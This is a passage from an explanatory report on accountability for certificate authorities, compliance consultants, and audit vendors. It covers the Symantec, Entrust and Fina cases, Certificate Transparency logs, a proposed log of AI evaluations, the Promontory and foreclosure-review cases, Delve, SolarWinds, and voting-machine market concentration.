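Paid auditors did catch some of the problems, though. Symantec's audit reports for 2015 listed the test certificates, employees with unauthorised power to issue certificates, and missing audits for some customers that ran their own CAs under Symantec's name. Mozilla received these reports and did not object, and they had little effect until somebody else started asking questions.

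### Entrust, 2024

Entrust's mistakes were mostly clerical. It had issued 395 certificates to one organisation with "NA" in the state or province field, and 322 others with the wrong jurisdiction. Nobody broke into Entrust, and its certificates were not known to have helped an attacker.

The rules give a certificate authority at most five days to revoke faulty certificates, and Entrust repeatedly missed the deadline. Revocation breaks a customer's website unless the customer installs a replacement in time. In one incident, Entrust listed eight customers who resisted, some because they avoid changing their systems at the end of the year. Entrust had promised in 2020 that it would stop choosing not to revoke certificates. When it broke that promise, Mozilla described the original errors as fairly minor but Entrust's response, including a deliberate decision to continue issuing faulty certificates,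 as much worse.

Mike Shaver argued in the public discussion that a certificate authority's main duty is to web users, not to the authority's customers. Another participant replied that shareholders might disagree and that the law in some countries might differ. Only the customers pay the authority, which creates the conflict of interest behind the whole case.

The evidence came from Entrust's own incident reports and from outsiders who criticized them. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken commitments in such reports. Wilson (2024) announced the same conclusion a month later in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*. Neither announcement mentions an audit. One critic noted that Mozilla expects a CA to consult its auditor before delaying a revocation, and saw no sign that Entrust had done so.

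### How size slows the penalty

| Authority | Starting point | Chrome refuses new certificates | Chrome refuses all old certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Gmail user's post, 28 August 2011 | Within about a week | Within about a week |
| Symantec | Ayer's post, 19 January 2017 | Those issued after 1 December 2017 | About 23 October 2018 |
| Entrust | Google's decision, 27 June 2024 | Those issued after 11 November 2024 | As they expire |

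Symantec's customers had up to 21 months from the first post to replace their certificates. Google's engineers feared that banning the certificates immediately would produce so many error pages that people would learn to ignore security warnings. They also expected users to blame the browser if it acted alone. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out Google's compromise. Starting in April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it would reject all the rest from Symantec's old systems.

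Mozilla had wanted the first step to happen in December 2017. Google chose April partly because many companies avoid changing their systems around the new year. Markham told Mozilla's contributors that acting before Google would make Mozilla the first to risk breaking websites. Each browser maker therefore had a reason to wait for the others.

Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. According to DigiCert's press release in Vigilance Security Magazine, more than five million certificates had to be replaced.

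Size explains only part of the difference between the cases. An attacker was using a DigiNotar certificate against real people, so browser makers had to act at once. But the Dutch government also relied on DigiNotar, which slowed the clean-up. The last of the government certificates was not revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using other DigiNotar certificates after November, with extra precautions.

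Google imposed a less disruptive penalty on Entrust, a much smaller issuer of web certificates than Symantec had been. Chrome rejected only new Entrust certificates, so nobody had to replace a working one early. But Ayer's *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* explains that much other software copies Mozilla's root store without its cut-off dates, so some programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates and others would reject the old ones too.

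A CA could also backdate a certificate to get around the cut-off. Firefox used the date the CA wrote in the certificate, while Chrome used timestamps from public logs, which a CA cannot backdate without a log operator's help.

Entrust stayed in the market for a while by vetting applicants for another CA, SSL.com. In January 2025 the CA Sectigo bought Entrust's certificate customers and contracts, as a Sectigo representative confirmed in *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025). Customers could move because one CA's certificate works as well as another's. Customers of other kinds of compliance vendors often find it harder to switch.

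Shorter certificate lifetimes make this kind of penalty take effect sooner. When browsers dropped Entrust, a certificate could last 398 days, so the last ones would expire more than a year after the cut-off. The industry lowered the maximum to 200 days in March 2026 and plans to reach 47 days in 2029. A browser maker will then be able to phase out a CA of any size in under seven weeks, provided that the CA's customers can switch.

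### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar break-in helped motivate Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates. The logs let the owner of a web address find a false certificate issued for it, but they do not stop a CA from issuing one.

The logs depend on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a log of eight certificates, the operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root hash. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Altering any certificate changes the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

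An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For certificate 3, the operator supplies the hash of certificate 4, the combined hash of certificates 1 and 2, and the combined hash of certificates 5 to 8. The checker hashes certificate 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed root.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 2³⁰ certificates, or about 1.07 billion, therefore needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Downloading the fingerprints of all the certificates instead would take about 34 gigabytes.

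A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a checker saved the root when the log held four certificates, and the log now holds eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of certificates 5 to 8. If hashing the saved root together with this hash gives the new root, the first four certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

Updating the tree takes time, and a website may need its certificate at once. The system therefore starts with a promise:

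1. The CA sends a draft of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it carries valid timestamps from enough logs, typically at least two.
5. Monitoring services read the new entries and alert the owners of the addresses.

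Step 4 gives CAs a reason to log their certificates, because browsers that enforce it refuse any certificate kept out of the logs. Chrome and Apple's Safari have enforced it since 2018, and Firefox since 2025.

### Who checks the log

A timestamp proves only that the log operator promised to add the certificate to the log. Browsers do not normally request an inclusion proof during a visit, because the request would slow the connection and could reveal to the log operator which site the person was visiting. Chrome checks a sample of timestamps afterwards.

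A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log. It might show the victim's browser a tree containing a false certificate and show everyone else a tree without it. Each version would pass its own inclusion and consistency proofs. This is called a split view, and people who received different roots can expose it only by comparing them. Independent witnesses can do this by signing each root they see, but browsers do not yet depend on such signatures for ordinary certificates.

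The attack is harder because Chrome requires timestamps from logs run by different operators. An attacker would need a CA and at least two log operators to cooperate, or would have to steal their keys.

The logs' mathematical checks have caught accidental errors. In 2021, because of a single wrong bit in one of DigiCert's logs, the log's published root hash could not be reproduced from its entries. Outside monitors noticed, and the log had to stop accepting new certificates.

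Monitoring is less reliable. In 2019 Bingyu Li and colleagues tested five monitoring services using about three million certificates from 6,000 websites. No service could guarantee a complete list of the certificates for an address, and for some addresses even the five lists combined were probably incomplete. Website owners could hardly check the logs themselves, because the logs grew by about five million records a day. The researchers did not measure whether any attacks went unnoticed.

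### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates web names into numerical addresses. Millions of devices use it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without permission.

Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, but the first public alarm came more than 18 months after the first certificate, in a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's channel for security researchers, and staff misfiled both reports. Cloudflare responded on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. On the same day, Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid.

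Few organisations were better placed than Cloudflare to notice the unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, because it operates logs and sells monitoring to its customers. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits to three mistakes. Its monitor did not raise alerts for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also filtered alerts so poorly that staff could not keep up with them, and because there were so many, it had not switched on alerts for all of its own addresses.

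Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It also said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack. An attacker would have needed a private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's did not.

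Detection also took some luck. Most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not check whether a certificate is logged, so these certificates would still have worked in that software if Fina had not logged them. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare raised the alarm.

### Private companies as regulators

Browser makers have done most of the disciplining of CAs, though nobody elected them. Google is the most powerful, and it also runs a CA that competes with the ones it judges. Google and Apple were customers of a Symantec programme that let large companies run their own CAs. Under its policy, Google judges whether a CA's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it, which gives Google a lot of discretion. Some of its evidence is also private. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) mentions an internal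 tool that Google uses to monitor CAs.

In these cases, though, outsiders could check most of the evidence. Mozilla listed Symantec's failures, and Symantec confirmed that the facts were accurate. Mozilla, which is owned by a non-profit foundation, made its own decision on Entrust after a public discussion. Browser makers also have a commercial reason to be careful, because users may leave a browser that blocks too many sites. This protects certificate authorities, especially large ones, from rash decisions.

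The European Union tried to shift some of this power to governments through its revised regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, which took effect in 2024. Article 45 obliges browsers to recognise website certificates from providers that a member state has approved, and to show users the legal identity of the site's owner. Browser makers may act against such certificates only if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity, and they must notify the authorities.

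Supporters argued that national supervisors answer to courts and parliaments, while a few American companies could shut a European provider out of the market. Hundreds of security researchers warned in a 2023 open letter that a government could use an approved CA to intercept its citizens' traffic, and that browser makers could not promptly remove that CA or demand extra safeguards such as public logging. Legislators added a statement that browser makers remain free to choose how they secure and encrypt web traffic. This statement may allow browser makers to display a state-approved identity without trusting the same provider for encryption, but how far that freedom extends is still debatable.

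The record partly supports the researchers. The Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September 2011, 11 days after the government and most browser makers had withdrawn their trust in the company. In the 1.1.1.1 case, Cloudflare found that an EU trust service accepted Fina when three of the four big root stores did not. But two cases are too few to show that state supervisors are generally worse. They also leave unresolved the complaint that a CA has no independent body to appeal to.

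### The rules in 2026

Browser makers have started to remove certificate authorities for persistent carelessness without waiting for an attack. Google did so again in 2025, when a second notice called *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* announced that Chrome would stop trusting Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary by default.

Browser makers are also limiting how much trust any CA can accumulate. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Firefox stops trusting a CA's root key for websites once the key is more than 15 years old. Keys from 2006 and 2007 reached their cut-off in April 2026. From September 2027, Chrome will accept at most two active website roots from each CA, according to DigiCert.

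Delegation still causes problems, as it did at Symantec. In August 2026 the Japanese CA SECOM reported a complaint from Google. SECOM had signed a certificate that extended Chrome's trust to CAs run by another company, without Google's prior approval.

Logging rules have become stricter. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a blog post by a certificate seller, reports that CAs in Chrome's root store had to log every website certificate by 15 June 2026. Previously, a CA could issue an unlogged certificate for software that did not check for logging. The rule would not have applied to Fina, which was not in that root store.

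The next design makes the log part of the certificate. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are large, and an ordinary certificate needs several. Google (2026) therefore plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates. A CA puts a large batch of certificates in a tree and signs its root hash, and each website sends the browser a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. A CA then cannot issue a valid certificate without putting it in the tree.

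The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google and Cloudflare are testing the method on real traffic. Google plans to invite established log operators to help launch it in early 2027 and to set the entry requirements for other CAs later that year. Outside monitors would then matter more, because the organisations that now watch the CAs would be the first to run the new system.

### What a log of AI evaluations could record

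An evaluator of AI models could make a log entry when a developer hires it and another when it finishes. The entries could contain:

- the names of the developer and the evaluator, and the dates
- a hash of the exact model and safeguards under test
- a hash of the test plan, fixed before testing starts
- a hash of the full report, and of any later correction

Hashes would let the parties keep the documents confidential. If a regulator later obtained the report, it could check that nobody had changed it since the date of the entry. The evaluator would need to add a random value to each document before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess the contents of a short document and check the guess against its hash.

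Such a log would work best against opinion shopping. A developer that hired three evaluators and published one result would still have three opening entries in the log, and a cancelled test would leave an opening entry with no closing entry. An evaluator could also search the log for reports forged in its name.

A public log would not expose a lenient evaluator. The owner of a web address can recognise a false certificate immediately because it knows which ones it ordered, but nobody has equivalent knowledge of whether a model deserved to pass. The log also could not show that customers are using the model that the evaluator tested. Outsiders would need other evidence for that, such as remote attestation by the chip that runs the model.

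Someone would also have to refuse unlogged AI evaluation results. Browsers automatically check whether certificates have been logged, billions of times a day, and reject those that haven't. For AI, a regulator, insurer or large customer would have to insist on logging, and a developer could still run tests in secret. The log would at least be easy to read, since evaluators produce very few reports compared with the millions of certificates that CAs issue every day.

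Expiry dates would help with the problem Symantec posed. If every evaluation lapsed after a few months, a regulator could stop accepting new ones from a bad evaluator without cancelling all its past work at once. But a website can get a certificate from another CA in minutes, while a new evaluation may take weeks and requires access to the model. A regulator that wants to be able to drop an evaluator needs a second evaluator that already has that access.

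## Case reports from financial and security compliance vendors

Web certificates are public, so outsiders can check a certificate authority's work. Consultants' reports on banks and accountants' reports on software companies mostly stay private. Outsiders learn what went wrong only after a regulator publishes an order, a legislature calls witnesses or somebody leaks the files. This evidence varies in weight. A regulator's finding follows an investigation, though the firm may dispute it. An admission comes from the firm itself. No official body has yet tested an allegation.

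### Promontory and Standard Chartered

In the first half of 2010 Standard Chartered, a British bank, told American regulators that it had evaded US sanctions. Its lawyers hired Promontory Financial Group, a consultancy in Washington, to find and review old payments involving sanctioned countries and people. According to Zagaris (2016), Promontory earned $54.5 million from this job and $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014. Promontory reported to the regulators on what the bank had done while also advising the bank on its relations with them, as it had since 2009.

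Promontory sent reports to New York's bank regulator throughout 2010 and 2011. The regulator relied on them in part when it settled with Standard Chartered in September 2012. The bank paid $340 million over about 59,000 transactions, worth roughly $250 billion, for Iranian customers.

A year later the regulator began to investigate Promontory itself. It collected thousands of documents and took sworn testimony from seven current and former employees. In August 2015 it concluded that Promontory had shown "a lack of independent judgment" in certain reports. By Zagaris's account, it found that Promontory had changed its drafts in the bank's favour, sometimes because the bank or its lawyers asked and sometimes on its own initiative:

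- At the request of the bank's lawyers, it stopped calling one group of payments "potential violations" and used a long, vague phrase instead.
- It renamed a section headed "New Potential Violations" as "Highlights of Changes".
- It left out timelines that would have shown violations increasing.
- It softened wording to avoid further questions from regulators.

The regulator also found that some of the testimony from Promontory's witnesses lacked credibility, Banking Finance Law Daily (2015) reported.

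Promontory called the action "regulatory overreach" and said the regulator had misread a few emails taken out of context. Promontory had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion, and it said two years of investigation had revealed no substantive errors in that work.

Both sides could be right, because a consultant can count every payment correctly and still describe the results so mildly that a regulator sees no reason to worry. A back-check like the ones in Gujarat would not have caught this, because the evidence was in the differences between successive drafts.

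Promontory Financial Group and the New York State Department of Financial Services settled 15 days after the regulator published its findings. Under the agreement, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015), Promontory paid $15 million, about 22% of what it had earned from the bank. For six months, it could not accept new work that required access to New York's confidential supervisory information, but it kept its existing work. It also agreed to document every change that a client or the client's lawyer suggests making to a report for the regulator.

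Promontory admitted only that "in certain instances" its actions had not met the regulator's "current requirements" for consultants, a wording that applied the requirements of 2015 to work from 2010 and 2011. Its lawyer said the firm had refused to admit that it lacked independence, integrity or autonomy. Zagaris cites a press report that Promontory had earlier offered about $20 million to avoid both a suspension and an admission of wrongdoing. If that report is right, the firm was more worried about the suspension and the admission than about the fine.

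### Two other firms, and what gave New York its leverage

New York's regulator had already settled with two much larger firms.

| Firm | Date of settlement | Client bank | Payment | Period without new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | June 2013 | Standard Chartered | $10 million | One year |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) | August 2014 | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi | $25 million | Two years |
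| Promontory | August 2015 | Standard Chartered | $15 million | Six months |

PwC changed its report more bluntly than Promontory did. In the eleventh month of a 12-month review, PwC learned that the bank had told its staff to strip payment messages of details that would have set off sanctions alerts, so the records PwC was searching might have been incomplete. PwC wrote in a draft report that it would have investigated more deeply had it known. It removed this warning at the bank's request, and the final report stated instead that the instructions had not made the data less complete. Zagaris also reports that PwC deleted the English translation of the bank's instructions.

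New York had leverage over these consultants, though it licensed none of them, because a banking law let it decide who could see confidential supervisory information, which almost every consultant to a regulated bank needs. Losing that access is like being removed from a browser's root store, except that it affects work in only one state. Zagaris thinks the settlement with Promontory also spared the regulator a court fight over whether it could issue findings against a firm it did not regulate.

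Promontory's lawyer argued that the agency had a conflict of interest as well. Benjamin Lawsky, who had run the agency, had left to start his own consulting firm, and the lawyer said action against Promontory would benefit that firm. The lawyer asked for another authority to take over the case.

Deloitte's settlement contained the most detailed safeguards. A consultant must disclose three years of past work for the bank, report serious disagreements with it, and record any recommendations it ignores. The regulator also meets the consultant at least once a month. Promontory and PwC made their changes before the final report, and these rules let the regulator see the work at that stage.

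### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In September 2010, news broke that staff at several American mortgage companies had been signing foreclosure papers without checking them. The following April, federal regulators ordered 14 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, to hire outside consultants to search the files for borrowers the servicers had harmed. The servicers would then compensate those borrowers. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

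Each servicer proposed its own consultant, signed the contract and paid the bills. The regulators vetted the consultants and approved the contracts. In May 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, dismissed one consultant over concerns about its independence.

At the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Outsourcing Accountability?* (2013), senators asked why the regulators had let the banks hire the consultants. Daniel Stipano, the OCC's deputy chief counsel, answered that the agency would have had to triple or quadruple its staff to do the work itself. Hiring consultants directly would have required competitive bidding, and the OCC expected challenges from losing bidders to delay payments to borrowers. Senator Jack Reed pointed out that the chosen method had also taken a long time.

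The orders allowed 120 days for the reviews. Consultants told GAO that one loan file could run to more than 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to review. One consultant wrote 16,000 test questions. The regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance after the orders, so the consultants were learning the rules as they worked.

The seven firms that did the reviews collected more than $2 billion in total. Two of them had at first expected to earn between $5 million and $8 million. PwC told the senators that it charged about $190 million to U.S. Bank, $175 million to Citibank and $60 million to SunTrust. American Banker calculated a bill of $250 million for a fourth servicer, or $12,500 for each of 20,000 loans. That servicer expected to pay harmed homeowners only $35 million to $60 million.

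PwC billed by the hour on that fourth job. Hourly fees give a consultant a reason to prolong the work, whatever the results. This differs from the problem in Gujarat, where auditors charged too little to do the job properly. Neither GAO nor the hearing established that any consultant padded its hours, and the changing guidance alone would have added a lot of work.

### Why nobody knows how many borrowers the banks harmed

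The regulators asked for samples precise to 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, but did not say how many errors the consultants should expect. In eight of the 14 reviews, the consultants assumed there would be none. Under that assumption, about 100 files are enough for each category of loan. If 3% of the files in a category contain errors, the chance that 100 randomly chosen files contain none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. A sample without errors therefore supports the conclusion that the error rate is below 3%, but a single error undermines that conclusion, and the consultant has to look further.

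Other consultants expected error rates of 3% or 10%, and some drew samples of about 370 files. In two sampling plans that GAO compared, one consultant would look further after finding a single error and the other only after finding five. Borrowers with the same grievance could therefore have had different chances of compensation, depending on which company handled their mortgage.

When the regulators abandoned most of the reviews, they cited an error rate of 6.5%, which they later revised to 4.2%. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted press reports of 11% at Wells Fargo, 9% at Bank of America and 0.6% at JPMorgan Chase. The OCC conceded that the roughly 100,000 files behind its figure were not a random sample.

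The true error rate could be higher or lower than these figures. After the review ended, consultants told the Federal Reserve that some of the reported errors were only missing documents that the servicer might have supplied later. But a congressional letter on Vote Smart describes internal documents in which several consultants reported very high error rates in several categories just before the review ended. The consultants had planned random samples that might have shown the true rate, but the regulators stopped the work first.

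By late 2012 the projected completion dates ranged from the end of 2013 to late 2016, and no borrower had received a cheque. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review* reports that payments and other help then replaced the reviews. Fifteen servicers paid about $3.9 billion in cash to more than 4.4 million borrowers, an average of nearly $890 each, and provided $6.1 billion of other help, such as easier loan terms. The amounts depended on a borrower's category, not on evidence of harm. The Federal Reserve believes the cash exceeded what borrowers would probably have received from the full review. The consultants had earned more than half as much as the borrowers were paid.

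In *Testimony of Daniel P. Stipano* (2013), the OCC's lawyer conceded that the approach "did not serve the agency's objectives" and blamed poor planning. GAO blamed complexity, vague guidance and weak monitoring. Neither concluded that the consultants had favoured the banks that paid them. The episode is therefore better evidence of badly specified work than of bias. A regulator that paid the consultants from a central pool but gave them the same instructions would probably have had most of the same problems.

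### Whom did the consultants work for?

Promontory, which reviewed files for Wells Fargo, Bank of America and PNC, testified that in such reviews it was "working for the regulator". The Federal Reserve's lawyer testified that consultants hired under the Fed's orders "work for the organization that retained them". The OCC had required the servicers to state in their contracts that the consultants took direction from the regulators. Reed asked for documents showing that the consultants had done so, and Stipano did not know whether any existed.

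The OCC had also told one of the seven firms in writing, more than once, to improve its work. Stipano would not name the firm to Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the hearing, because the information came from confidential bank supervision. Promontory, PwC and Deloitte each testified that they were not the firm. Such secrecy weakens the argument that reputation keeps verifiers honest. A bank choosing a consultant could not know which firm had done poor work, so the firm stood to lose little business.

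Punishing a consultant directly was even harder. Stipano explained that the OCC had to prove knowing or reckless misconduct that caused the bank more than minimal loss or had a significant adverse effect on it. A false pass may do neither, since the bank benefits from it. In a 2008 case, a court ruled that the contractor must also have taken part in the business of banking. It found that the accounting firm Grant Thornton had not done so by auditing a bank's mortgage programme, even though the bank had hired an auditor under an agreement with the OCC. The OCC asked Congress for wider powers.

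At the time of the hearing, the OCC had no written standards for judging a consultant's independence. Seven months later it published *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (2013), which sets standards for cases of serious lawbreaking, fraud or harm to consumers. The bank must disclose the work the consultant has done for it over at least the past three years. The contract must let the OCC read drafts, meet the consultant in private and order the bank to end the engagement. If New York's regulator had read Promontory's drafts in 2010, it could have seen the wording change. But the bank still proposes the consultant and signs the contract.

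### Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 security certificates and other evidence of compliance. It promised to use AI to do in days what usually takes months. It went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2024 and raised $32 million in July 2025.

In December 2025 a few hundred Delve customers received an email claiming that Delve had exposed their audit reports in a publicly accessible Google spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. People at several of these companies compared notes. An anonymous accusation followed in March 2026, from deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*. The author, who claims to work for one of the customers, makes these allegations:

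- Delve's forms came filled in with evidence of things that had never happened, such as board meetings and security exercises.
- Customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work. At the author's company, more than half of the listed measures did not exist.
- Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence.
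- Over six months, more than 99% of customers went through one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, which approved the reports without properly checking them.

WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* includes the allegation that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

Delve disputes the claims. According to Inc., Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. It has also denied that it issues reports.

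Templates plausibly explain much of the text, because every SOC 2 report describes the same criteria and auditors reuse their own wording. Templates cannot explain identical test results, because companies differ in how well they run their security. If only one honest audit in 100 turns up a fault worth reporting, the chance that 494 honest audits turn up none is 0.99⁴⁹⁴, or about 0.7%. Counting the faults in the leaked reports would therefore be a better test than comparing their wording.

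Delve denies that it issues reports, which is formally correct because an accountant has to sign a SOC 2 report. But the accountants allegedly did little more than sign. Their working papers would show whether they designed and ran their own tests, and the bodies that license and review accountants can demand those papers more easily than customers can. If the allegation is true, the audit firms failed in the duty that matters most to people who rely on the reports, whatever Delve's software did.

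Deepdelver, who accused Delve, admits that their own company knew the policies it adopted from Delve were inaccurate and that it would "technically be lying" to anyone who received them, but it did not have time to rewrite them. The company wanted the report to win customers. Cole and Cooley described the same motive in investors who wanted a top rating to get around a rule. Some of Delve's customers may have been deceived, and others may not have wanted to look closely.

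Delve's low price was another warning sign. Deepdelver says Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the customer's systems. At $30 an hour, the penetration test alone would use up the whole fee. Delve had $32 million from investors and could afford to sell at a loss for a while, so the price does not prove that anyone skipped the work. But according to deepdelver, the customer got only an automated scan.

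Customers and investors acted before any ruling. Inc. reports that three of Delve's customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms. WeMoral reports that Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. Neither the lawsuit nor the loss of an investor establishes the facts. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable.

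Any one of these reports might have looked normal to the customer who bought it. The suspicious pattern appeared only when people could compare hundreds of them. An accreditor or professional body could routinely make this comparison if verifiers had to file their reports with it, and software can easily find near-duplicates.

### When someone breaks into the vendor

Compliance and security tools attract attackers because they have wide access to customers' systems. A compliance platform that gathers evidence automatically needs credentials for its customers' cloud accounts, code repositories and staff records. A security scanner often runs on the machines that build each new version of a product, alongside the passwords and signing keys those machines use. Such tools normally read many files, so data theft through them is hard to distinguish from normal activity.

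Breaking into one vendor can also give an attacker access to all of its customers. If an attacker needs six weeks to break into a single company, breaking into 500 companies one at a time would take about 58 years. Breaking into a vendor that serves all 500 would be far faster, even if it took a year.

The best-known example is the SolarWinds breach of 2020. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that monitors computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added hidden code. From March 2020, SolarWinds signed the altered program as its own and sent it to customers as a routine update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders went further into far fewer networks, including those of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

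The update had a genuine signature, so customers who checked it could confirm that the file came from SolarWinds, but not that SolarWinds' systems had not been compromised. Nobody raised a public alarm until December, when FireEye, a security company that used Orion, investigated a theft of its own hacking tools and traced it to the update.

Orion monitored networks rather than certifying compliance, but a compliance tool with similar access carries the same risk. Customers can limit the damage by giving such a tool read-only access and credentials that expire quickly. Restricting access further also limits what the tool can check, since it cannot detect errors in settings it has no permission to read.

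If deepdelver's account of the spreadsheet is right, Delve exposed its customers without any break-in, by leaving confidential reports where anyone with the link could read them. According to WeMoral, Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker.

### How common are these failures?

Well-documented failures are weak evidence of how often verifiers fail. The OCC alone required banks to hire independent consultants in about 190 of its 600 formal enforcement actions between 2008 and 2012. According to Stipano, consultants' reviews of bank transactions over ten years led to thousands of new or corrected reports to the authorities, covering about $23 billion of suspicious activity.

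Some failures probably stay hidden. New York's three settlements involved banks that were already in trouble over sanctions, so the regulator had a reason to re-examine their consultants' reports. Consultants to banks that attracted no suspicion may never have faced such scrutiny. If, hypothetically, only one bad report in ten came to light, three known cases would imply about 30 in total. The real rate can't be determined from case reports.

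To measure the failure rate, investigators would have to choose reports at random and examine the evidence behind each, as Gujarat's back-checkers did with pollution readings. A sample of 100 SOC 2 reports would be enough for a rough answer. If five lacked proper support, the investigators could say with 95% confidence that the true share was between about 2% and 11%. They would need the auditors' working papers, which a professional body could demand but an ordinary customer could not.

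## Market records on concentration, lock-in and takeovers

Customers who learn that a verifier has failed need another one. Market shares, contracts and merger announcements show whether they have one, and who owns it. The American voting equipment market has an unusually full public record. A county depends on its voting machine supplier for years, much as a regulator could come to depend on a testing firm, although the supplier sells the machines that laboratories check and is not itself a verifier.

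### A small market that is slow to enter

In November 2024 Dominion supplied voting equipment for more than a quarter of American registered voters, according to Votebeat's *What's next for Liberty Vote, the company formerly known as Dominion?* (2026). Only Election Systems & Software had a larger share. New Hampshire had certified two suppliers, so a town there that was unhappy with Dominion had one alternative.

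A new competitor needs money and time to get a voting system certified. Hovland (2026), a member of the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), submitted an agency report to Congress that shows how long the first certificate under the current guidelines took. The EAC adopted the guidelines in February 2021 and accredited the first laboratory to test against them in December 2022. It received the first application in February 2023 and issued the first certificate, to Hart, in July 2025, after more than 6,000 hours of laboratory work. Manufacturers typically pay a laboratory about $1 million to test a new system. By May 2026 only one other company, Smartmatic, had a certificate under these guidelines, though five manufacturers had systems in testing or had applied. State approval can then add months or even a year.

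The EAC estimates that replacing all the country's voting equipment in 2028 would cost $2.71 billion, or about $11.50 per registered voter. It based the figure partly on manufacturers' own price forecasts. The cost depends heavily on which voting method a place has already chosen. Replacement would cost almost $20 per voter where everyone who votes in person on election day uses a machine, but $8 where most people mark paper ballots by hand.

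Switching vendors costs a customer the most just after it buys equipment. Georgia would need about $182 million of equipment in 2028. If that equipment lasts ten years and the state abandons it after three, it loses 70% of the equipment's working life, worth about $127 million. In the tenth year it would lose almost nothing. Leases and payment plans, which seem to be becoming more common, spread out the cost but may commit a county for just as long.

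Officials told the EAC that they were reluctant to change voting machine manufacturers because of training, familiarity, long relationships and the discounts they get for trading in old machines. One state official did try to bring in another supplier, but it seemed interested only in the largest county. Procurement rules can also prolong dependence on a supplier. Louisiana chose a new supplier in 2018, but the governor voided the contract over mistakes in the bidding. In May 2026 the state was still testing systems from would-be bidders, and its secretary of state said parts for the old machines were impossible to find.

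A long relationship with a vendor may just mean that the machines work, and officials generally told the EAC that theirs did. No customer is completely locked in, either. Some places dropped Dominion after Donald Trump and his allies falsely accused it of rigging the 2020 election. These departures show that customers who can leave a supplier do not always do so for good reasons.

### A new owner for Dominion

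In October 2025 Scott Leiendecker, a former Republican election official, bought Dominion and renamed it Liberty Vote. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the price was undisclosed and that 27 states had used Dominion in 2024. Leiendecker's other company, KNOWiNK, is the country's leading maker of the electronic lists that poll workers use to check in voters. The two companies remain separate, but many counties now depend on the same person for both voter check-in and voting equipment.

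Dominion's customers learned of its sale to Liberty Vote at the same time as the public. Boulder County, a customer since 2017, assured voters in its *Statement on the Purchase of Dominion Voting Systems by Liberty Vote* (2025) that Colorado's safeguards were still in place. The partisan tone of the sale announcement upset other Colorado clerks, who calmed down after Leiendecker contacted many of them.

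New Hampshire's Ballot Law Commission questioned a Liberty Vote executive in December, two months after the sale. One member said that the state checks the background of a small restaurant's owner before granting a liquor licence. When another asked why Leiendecker had bought the company, the executive said the commission would have to ask him. The commission must approve changes to the technology, but the state's contract had already passed to the buyer, along with a promise to get the system certified under the 2021 guidelines by the end of 2026.

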